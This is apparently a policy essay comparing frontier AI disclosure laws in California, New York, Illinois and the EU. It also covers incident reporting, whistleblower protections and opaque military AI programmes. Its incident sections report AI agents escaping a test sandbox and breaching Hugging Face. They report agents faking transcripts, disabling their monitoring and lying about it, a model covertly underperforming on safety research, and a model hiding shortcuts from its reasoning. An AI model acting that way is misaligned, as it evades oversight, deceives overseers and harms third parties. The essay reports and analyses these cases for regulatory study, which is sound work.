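Illinois has gone furthest on verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that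 this date would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and keep the weights secure. The provider must publish a summary of the training data, but most other documentation goes to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also requires the provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains these duties in more detail.

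| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁵ calculations (presumption) |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No fixed deadline in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary code |
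| Annual compliance audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A million dollars is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that California can fine, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. New York's legislature approved fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the final amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state fines therefore add almost nothing to *C*, the previous section's term for the loss that a developer expects if outsiders catch it. A successful lawsuit for misleading the public about catastrophic risk might hurt a developer more through a damaged reputation and lost customers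 than through the fine.

The fines are small partly because the stricter bills failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals did not pass, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The American statutes therefore mostly require what the leading companies already do. That still has some value, since a company may drop a voluntary practice when a rival is about to release a better model.

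### Federal pre-emption

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one, and the Trump administration wants it to. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can lead to lawsuits, but only Congress or the courts can override a state law. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, which Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) described as "essentially a wish list" for a divided Congress.

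Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then drafted the bipartisan Great American AI Act. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the bill would set a single national baseline for transparency and accountability in frontier model development, and leave states largely free to regulate how people use AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal proposal on frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. OpenAI released a blueprint the same week in June. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that OpenAI wants a "reverse federalism" in which Washington adopts the substance of recent and pending state laws.

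The state laws still stood in late 2026. All three states can accept incident reports made under an equally strict federal rule in place of reports under their own laws, though Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states may be setting a national standard in the meantime, because a developer is unlikely to build separate versions of a frontier model for Chicago and Dallas.

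### What came to light in 2026

SB 53's supporters expected it to produce evidence as well as restrain companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. It describes an approach in which companies design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues think this suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. But more than a year after Newsom signed the bill, they were still advising California on how detailed a framework should be, how officials should sort incident reports and which companies the rules should cover. They also concluded that the state needs better evaluators and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

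The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, shows why incidents are a concern. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test when its models escaped the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 AI agents in the test (models that carry out tasks on their own) joined the attack. Agents got around the controls that separated them from the internet and from one another, and some faked the transcripts of their work. An in-house model that OpenAI did not intend to release was primarily responsible.

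OpenAI disclosed the breach to the public and to the EU's AI Office. California's law probably did not require it to report anything. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion;
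- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Nobody died at Hugging Face, so only the deception clause could apply. The agents faked transcripts, but during a test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI could have argued that the episode showed no materially increased risk of catastrophe. LawAI's lawyers think a developer cannot make that judgment with confidence. They also point out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the in-house model took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. If it didn't, SB 53's incident rules would not apply to it. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer might not have to report the theft until somebody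 got hurt.

The European duty to report was stronger but still uncertain. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches", but they do not bind the courts. The Act also applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not plan to put its in-house model there. LawAI argues that OpenAI still had to report the incident, mainly because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. A regulator should not have to rely on such a coincidence to learn about a breach.

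California responded to the disclosure with Executive Order N-9-26, which told state officials to recommend a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover escapes like this one. LawAI wants the state to make developers report theft of weights, evasion of controls and autonomous cyberattacks as soon as they happen, whether or not anyone is harmed. Its proposal would also attach the reporting duty to the developer, so that incidents involving smaller models count, and let officials demand records, take testimony and examine the systems involved. SB 53 currently requires little more than the incident's date, the reason it qualifies and a "short and plain" description, and the emergency office cannot require a follow-up.

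Two earlier incidents took longer to emerge. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

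No American state law would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, since nobody's life was in danger. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office, and doing so would not obviously substitute for telling the portal's owner. The delay also mattered beyond Australia, because a regulator that had heard about RubyGems in May or the Medicare portal in June could have asked OpenAI, before the Hugging Face breach in July, how it contained its agents. This assumes that OpenAI had noticed the earlier incidents by then. SB 53 does not require developers to look for incidents, so LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable ways of detecting them.

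By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later it described two more recent cases. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. The agents' behavior comes close to the deception that SB 53 makes reportable. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported it, because California keeps incident reports confidential.

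This evidence cannot show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than other developers' agents. A company that looks hard for misconduct and publishes what it finds will have a longer list than a company that does neither, even if their models are identical. The figures would be comparable only if every developer looked for the same events in roughly the same way, which no law yet requires.

### Two findings from inside the companies

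Some disclosures have taught outsiders about AI itself. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the task was presented as capabilities research and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

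OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and the company accepted that openly refusing many of these would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and the company could not find the exact cause.

No incident rule clearly required OpenAI to publish this. It matters for disclosure because every safety report depends on the developer knowing what its tests found. Developers increasingly use AI in their research, and if a model helping to test another model does poor work without revealing it, the company may unknowingly publish a false report. SB 53 penalizes materially false statements but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, and fines can't deter a mistake that the developer hasn't noticed.

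Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts it mentioned in this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

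No outsider could have discovered Google's error by questioning a finished model, because the evidence was in the records of a training run. Publishing the error warns other developers against repeating it and gives them little help in building a stronger model. Both sides of the argument between Hibbard and Alexander could accept this kind of openness. But the disclosure depended on Google's goodwill, since Google could lawfully have left the error out of a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments.

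### What companies still keep to themselves

The best known measure of what AI companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities. They score each company on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, compute, risks, and how people use the model after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their training compute, and the effects of their models in use.

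The scores before and after the fall are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed some indicators and added new companies. The index also measures how much a company publishes, not how safely it behaves. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle. The leading American developers belong to this group, and the researchers suspect that its members want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain nothing from a high one. IBM's excellent score offers little reassurance, since few people expect IBM to build the first dangerous model.

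The index concentrates on each company's flagship model, but the riskiest model may be one that the public has never heard of. SB 53 reaches internal deployment in four ways:

- The published framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.
- It must also explain how the company reviews its safety assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, and how it secures unreleased weights.
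- The company sends the emergency office its periodic summaries of any internal-use assessments.
- Critical safety incidents are reportable even if the model has never left the building.

By contrast, developers must publish the transparency report only when they deploy a model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes third parties who receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore use a model for a year to write code, design its successors and run its data centres without publishing anything about what it can do. Anthropic's brief mention of its in-house "Model 2" in August 2026 went beyond what this part of the law requires.

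The periodic summaries are also weaker than they look. They cover "any assessment" the company has made, so a company that makes no assessments has nothing to summarise. According to LawAI, California's law doesn't authorise the emergency office to share the summaries with anyone, even another state agency. New York's office will be able to pass them to other government bodies. LawAI proposes replacing the summaries with quarterly reports on each category of risk, including the risk from automating AI research, and requiring an update within 24 hours if a danger grows substantially. These reports would tell officials much more about the most important models.

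Developers in all three states may also redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Some redaction is sensible, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, and algorithmic secrets would help a rival. But the developer first decides what counts as a secret, and its lawyers may treat an embarrassing result as one.

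Illinois deals with this by giving the auditor access to everything. But the company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid note-taking, and it only has to give the state a redacted copy of the audit report. The only outsider guaranteed access to the full record is a firm that the developer chose and pays. Financial auditors work under a similar arrangement, and they have missed some famous frauds but caught many smaller ones. AI auditors will also come from a small pool of experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

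Even an outsider who has read everything a company discloses must still judge whether its tests were any good. If a company reports that its model could not help a novice make a dangerous virus, the reader needs to know how long the testers tried, whether the model had access to the internet and laboratory software, and whether the testers had disabled its refusals. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this by calling for results from models that are "fully elicited", meaning that the testers have tried to draw out everything the model can do. SB 53 calls for summaries, which may not give readers enough detail to tell a weak test from a good one.

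The Illinois audits will not settle the matter either. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that they check whether companies comply with their own standards. ARI, an advocacy group, complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics can then see what to object to, but the auditor would hold the company to the weaker version.

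### Whistleblowers

Employees can fill some of these gaps because they know which tests the company skipped and which results it left out. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. The version in AGORA, a collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Whoever files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's directors see the reports every quarter, except for any director accused in a report.

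The legal protection is fairly strong for people who qualify. An employee who sues must show that reporting the problem contributed to the company's retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

Few people qualify for protection. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This includes the safety team, but it may leave out an engineer who notices a strange instruction in the training code, an accountant who sees an unexplained bill for compute, or a security guard who knows who comes in at night. It also excludes contractors, whom the bill protected until late amendments removed them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Those amendments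 also removed the duty to report incidents that caused no actual harm and lowered the penalties.

California's general whistleblower law weakens this criticism, because it already protects ordinary employees who tell the authorities about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. SB 53 adds protection for reporting conduct that is dangerous but lawful, but only for covered employees. AI has so few legal safety standards that much dangerous conduct is lawful. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers that the company skipped an important test may have no protection unless skipping it broke a rule.

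The law also restricts covered employees to reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list omits journalists and the emergency office, even though the company's own incident reports go to that office. Illinois adds its emergency agency but defines a covered employee just as narrowly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York's final Act has no whistleblower provisions. None of these Acts would have protected the people who spoke to Mills in November 2026 about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

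This narrowness matters most for the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear. A chief executive who wanted to plant one in a model would keep the safety team away from it. The people most likely to notice would be those who handle the training data, approve code changes or monitor the compute budget. A law meant to expose such a plot should protect everyone who works on the models, including contractors, and let them report to the office that understands the subject.

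### Whether disclosure discourages testing

The most serious objection to these laws is that they give companies a reason not to test their models for dangerous abilities. A company that tests may have to tell the government, and perhaps the public, what it found. It can avoid reporting bad results by not testing, much as New York's heart surgeons avoided them by turning away the sickest patients.

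SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, which, as LawAI observes, gives them an incentive to assess those risks less thoroughly. The ban on false statements makes the incentive slightly worse, because a company that investigates a danger and plays it down faces more legal risk than one that never investigates. The main safeguard is that a large developer must describe how it assesses risks in a framework and can be fined for departing from it, for example by skipping a test it promised. But the developer writes the framework itself, and a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise little.

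The evidence from 2026 so far suggests that disclosure rules have not discouraged companies from running tests that could embarrass them. OpenAI tested for covert underperformance, found it and published the figures. Google described a mistake that outsiders would never have discovered. Both companies were still running such tests after SB 53 took effect. But two companies are a small sample, and nobody can count the tests that other developers decided not to run. The law has also put little pressure on developers, because its fines are tiny and it didn't cover most of the embarrassing material, so a stricter law might lead them to avoid more tests.

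Google's accident illustrates a risk in writing disclosure rules. When the training process penalised the shortcuts that the model admitted to, the model admitted to fewer and hid more. Companies differ from models in that their staff may act on conscience as well as legal advice, but a rule that penalises only those who disclose problems gives companies, like models, a reason to stop disclosing them.

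The objection applies much less to rules that don't let the developer choose the tests. Legislators can specify a minimum set of tests, or require reports of events that happen whether or not anyone assesses them, such as a break-in by an AI agent or the theft of model weights. An auditor can then look for incidents that the company failed to report. After the containment failures of 2026, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called voluntary company reports insufficient and asked for mandatory ones backed by a power to investigate.

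Legislators can also reduce the legal risk of reporting incidents honestly. The EU's code already states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further by copying aviation, where people who report a safety problem can gain protection from sanctions. Such a rule would need limits, or a reckless developer could escape sanctions by reporting promptly. A sensible version would protect the report itself but leave the developer liable for the conduct that led to it, with a heavier penalty if the developer had known about the problem and kept quiet.

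## State AI programmes that disclosure law does not reach

California can fine OpenAI for a late incident report, but it has no such power over the Pentagon because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating federal agencies. California's SB 53 also does not apply to a private company where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. Some AI projects are therefore beyond any disclosure duty, but it is much less clear how much frontier work they do and whether anyone outside them can check it.

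### The European exemptions

The text of the EU AI Act adopted by the Council of the European Union excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it can cover private contractors as well as ministries. *Recital 24* of the Act justifies the exemption partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and partly by the international law that already governs armed forces. That international law does little for transparency. Many states have a treaty duty to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but they don't have to publish the review.

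The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so a company that sells the same chatbot to the public and to an air force must still meet its civilian duties. The exemption also mentions only AI systems, while the duties on frontier developers apply to general-purpose models, so a developer would still have those duties if an army also bought its model. But the duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the EU market, and a model that a defence ministry commissions for itself may never reach it. A separate clause excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so even a civilian laboratory could rely on it if it trained a model and sold it to nobody.

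According to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, other laws may narrow the exemption, and national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing. In 2020 the EU's highest court held that a government ordering phone companies to hand over data could not escape EU privacy law merely by invoking national security. Someone could bring a similar case about an AI system, but only if they knew it existed.

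The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Article 8 of the treaty requires "adequate transparency and oversight". However, the treaty text, included in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests and excludes national defence altogether. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption".

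The Council of Europe's AI treaty has separate exemptions for national security and defence. An official commentary from the Council (2024) explains that security agencies must still obey human rights law and respect democratic institutions, and that the treaty still covers a dual-use system when a government uses it for other purposes. The defence exemption has no such conditions, though other international law still applies to armies. Neither exemption gives outsiders a right to learn that a programme exists. By September 2026 the treaty had 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Ratifying it would not require any signatory to disclose a military model.

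### What American law requires

No American statute requires the Defense Department or an intelligence agency to publish a safety report on an AI model. The existing rules are mostly internal or require reports to Congress. A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Congress has also told the department to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

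In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum that required national security agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact AI uses and banned a few uses, including taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A president can withdraw such a memorandum without asking Congress. The memorandum dealt mainly with how agencies use AI, and it did not require an agency that trained a frontier model to disclose the model's capabilities to the public.

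Civilian agencies have to disclose more. In April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, listed 3,611 current or planned uses of AI, 70% more than in the last Biden inventory. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) found that most entries were a single sentence long. The Department of Energy is testing AI to control nuclear reactors, and the Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to predict misconduct by new inmates. Either project might be sensible, but the inventory doesn't give enough detail to judge. Agencies must consult the public only about uses they label "high impact", and they apply the label inconsistently.

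The budget office's instructions exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing their individual uses of AI. Public contracts provide a little of the missing information. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) counted 1,743 new federal contracts that mentioned AI in their descriptions between September 2023 and March 2026, compared with 489 in roughly the previous twenty months. The count leaves out classified contracts and any whose description doesn't use the term.

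### Chips for the spy agencies and an unpublished framework

In May 2026 a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), revealed a secret request for $9 billion to buy AI chips for the intelligence agencies. The White House had approved the request, but Congress had not yet. The administration was moving $800 million from other budgets to get some computing capacity sooner. A shortage of Nvidia's newest chips had kept the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) from running the latest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company and the government were finalising a classified contract for it.

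The officials who spoke to the newspaper described hardware for testing and using models that companies had already trained, but the same hardware could train a new one. If each chip cost $60,000, including its share of the building, $9 billion would buy 150,000 chips, which is within the range that developers use for pre-training. The story does not suggest that an agency plans to do this, but it is good evidence of an opaque programme, whose existence and rough cost became public because officials talked to reporters.

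The White House has also kept its rules for examining private models secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* notes that the framework is voluntary and that the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU, which publishes its criteria.

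Officials finished the framework in August and discussed it with leading companies, but the administration decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any allied government would get early access to the models, and companies left out of the discussions did not know what the framework contained. That makes it hard for them to prepare for any threshold it sets. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that smaller developers complained.

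A commentary in Semafor acknowledges critics' point that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or cars, but suggests that the administration has little to hide yet because the process is so new. That could well be true, but publishing a draft now would let outside experts improve the process before anyone depends on it. The government has a better reason to classify the hacking tests themselves, because they might reveal software flaws that it knows about, and developers could train their models to pass them. Neither risk justifies hiding the list of participants or the appeals procedure.

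The government may also have cut back its own publications. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reported that the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, to stop releasing its evaluations. The tests continue, and the results go to other officials. If this report is right, the public has lost one of the few checks on companies' safety claims that the companies did not fund.

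### Will Washington build its own model?

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as humans at every mental task. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* recommended long government contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest defence priority for their supply orders. These measures would fund private firms and speed up their work, but they don't require a secret laboratory. In November 2025 the Trump administration announced the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to use AI in science, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. A published executive order launched the programme, so its existence is public, although some of its work may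 be secret.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes a three-hour forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The participants considered an AI system that could make leading teams' research on algorithms go ten times faster. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first such system, assuming that someone in the United States would do so by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

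On average, participants put the chance of a US government project at 34%. Forecasters gave 28% and policy experts 40%, and the average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. The most likely form was a government-led consortium of laboratories, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. A government laboratory and nationalising a company midway through each got 4%. Participants thought that fear of China might push the US government to start a project, but that AI progress could be too quick for it to organise one in time. They also doubted that Congress would fund one.

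The workshop gave its eleven participants data on 35 American inventions to compare with AI. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the notable past AI systems, so an estimate of whether it will lead AI development depends heavily on which of these AI resembles. A simple model that treated all five categories as equally informative put the chance at 59%, far above what the participants settled on. Their estimates barely changed after hours of evidence and discussion. Eleven people's guesses are weak evidence, but they are enough to suggest that confidence in either direction is unwise.

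A government-led project could be quite open. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control such a project if it succeeded. Multiplying that average by the average chance that a government-led project succeeds first gives about a 16% chance that a military or intelligence project would build the first system of this kind. That project would probably be classified. The definition leaves out a government that obtains a powerful model after a company has trained it. The NSA's use of Mythos would therefore not count, although the public knows almost nothing about what the agency does with it. Secret use of private models is already happening, so it deserves at least as much attention as a secret national laboratory.

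### Classifying research

The main executive order on classification, signed in 2009, lets the government classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. The government may not classify basic research that has no clear connection with national security, or classify information to conceal crimes or avoid embarrassment. The order therefore covers work at a weapons laboratory or a defence contractor, but not an independent company's discovery of a better way to train models.

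The Atomic Energy Act treats certain nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. Congress has not applied the same rule to AI research. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government forbid an inventor from disclosing the contents of a patent application, and more than 5,000 such orders are in force. An AI company can avoid these orders by not applying for a patent, and it will often prefer to keep its algorithms secret anyway.

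The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop someone publishing. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked an article in *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that computer source code is protected speech. AI model weights are a harder case, because they are numbers that no human can read and their main use is to run a machine.

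People who accept access to secrets give up much of this protection. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's profits from a book he had published without the agency's permission. The agreement Snepp had signed was sufficient grounds, even though the government did not argue that the book contained classified information.

A government that wants secret AI research can hire an AI company instead of censoring it. The researchers get security clearances, the work belongs to the government, and the usual classification rules apply. The US Constitution protects a researcher who wants to publish, but it gives the public no general right to see government information. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request federal records but exempts properly classified material and trade secrets. A classified contract with an AI company may well fall under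 both exemptions.

### China's filings and its army's shopping lists

China demands more from AI companies before they launch a product than the United States does. Since August 2023, rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion. Companies tell the Cyberspace Administration of China where their training data came from and how the model performed on a set of test questions. The public list gives little more than the name of the service, the company and a registration number.

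Very little of this disclosure is made public, and it is mostly about content. A 2024 technical standard for the assessments listed 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". It also covers discrimination, privacy and other matters that a Western regulator would recognise. But an official who has checked that a chatbot avoids forbidden political subjects may know nothing about its ability to design a weapon. The 2023 rules also leave out organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, which exempts the military and any company that keeps its best model in-house.

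Chinese developers nevertheless publish a great deal voluntarily. DeepSeek has released weights and detailed technical papers, and in 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of how the company trained R1. Outsiders can learn more about R1's training from that paper than they can about the training of many American models, but it does not cover what DeepSeek does for the government.

Procurement records are more useful for that. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. The military was buying AI for uses including autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, logistics and electronic warfare, and the report estimated that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later study of awards from 2023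 and 2024, by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, found that many frequent winners were private firms with no declared state ownership. A foreign government that watched only the big state arms makers would miss these firms.

In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco promoted a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's AI. Reuters later found about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. Tenders record what army units want to buy, so they can't confirm that the systems work or that soldiers use them. Published records also leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most important ones.

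### Evidence and conjecture

Both countries have opaque military AI programmes, and neither government denies it. The evidence includes budgets, contracts, tenders and officials' statements. Claims that either government is secretly training a model at or beyond the commercial frontier are conjecture. People who make them usually argue that a government that expects AI to decide wars would want the best model for itself, and that both governments can pay for one.

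The congressional commission found that China was pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models. This supports suspicion about who controls Chinese companies, but it does not identify a hidden project. In May 2026, American spy agencies were short of chips to run the latest ChatGPT, so it seems unlikely that they already had a better model of their own. But the shortage concerned particular classified networks, and an agency with a covert project would be unlikely to tell a reporter about it. A covert frontier project is possible in either country, but no public evidence gives good reason to believe in a specific one.

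### Moving abroad

No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved abroad to escape a disclosure rule. The closest cases have other explanations. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but the usual explanation is that it wanted American investment and technology. American companies have planned huge data centres in the Gulf states, which offer cheap power and plentiful capital. When xAI objected to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, it sued the state.

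Moving to avoid disclosure law would often achieve little. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established" in the EU or elsewhere, so a company would have to give up its European customers as well as its European offices to escape it. With fines as small as California's, most companies would find it much cheaper to file the reports. Moving would make more sense for a developer that did not need customers because it used its model to trade shares or do its own research, or if the rules became strict enough to delay a valuable project. The absence of cases so far is evidence only about mild rules, and companies might respond differently to strict ones.

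### What governments gain and lose by secrecy

Governments have some good reasons for secrecy. Like companies, they need to keep thieves from learning how they guard their models' weights. Disclosure can also end a military advantage immediately. An enemy who knew which model guided a drone could buy or copy it and look for images that confuse it. If an agency disclosed that its AI could detect a certain kind of coded message, people would stop sending them.

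These reasons apply to particular details, and they rarely require a government to hide that a programme exists, roughly how large it is, who is responsible for it or whether it has had a serious accident. Officials tend to classify whole subjects anyway, because they may lose their careers for releasing too much but usually face no penalty for withholding too much.

In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the judge, saying that disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the basis of the modern state secrets privilege. About half a century later, the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report, which described an engine fire and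 missing heat shields but contained nothing important about the secret equipment.

OpenAI's customers, rivals and regulators learned from the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI disclosed it. But an agency whose classified AI agents falsified their work might tell nobody outside the agency, and other agencies could repeat the mistake. Classified networks never connect to the public internet, so an agent there could not easily break into a company's servers, but it could still mislead an analyst choosing targets.

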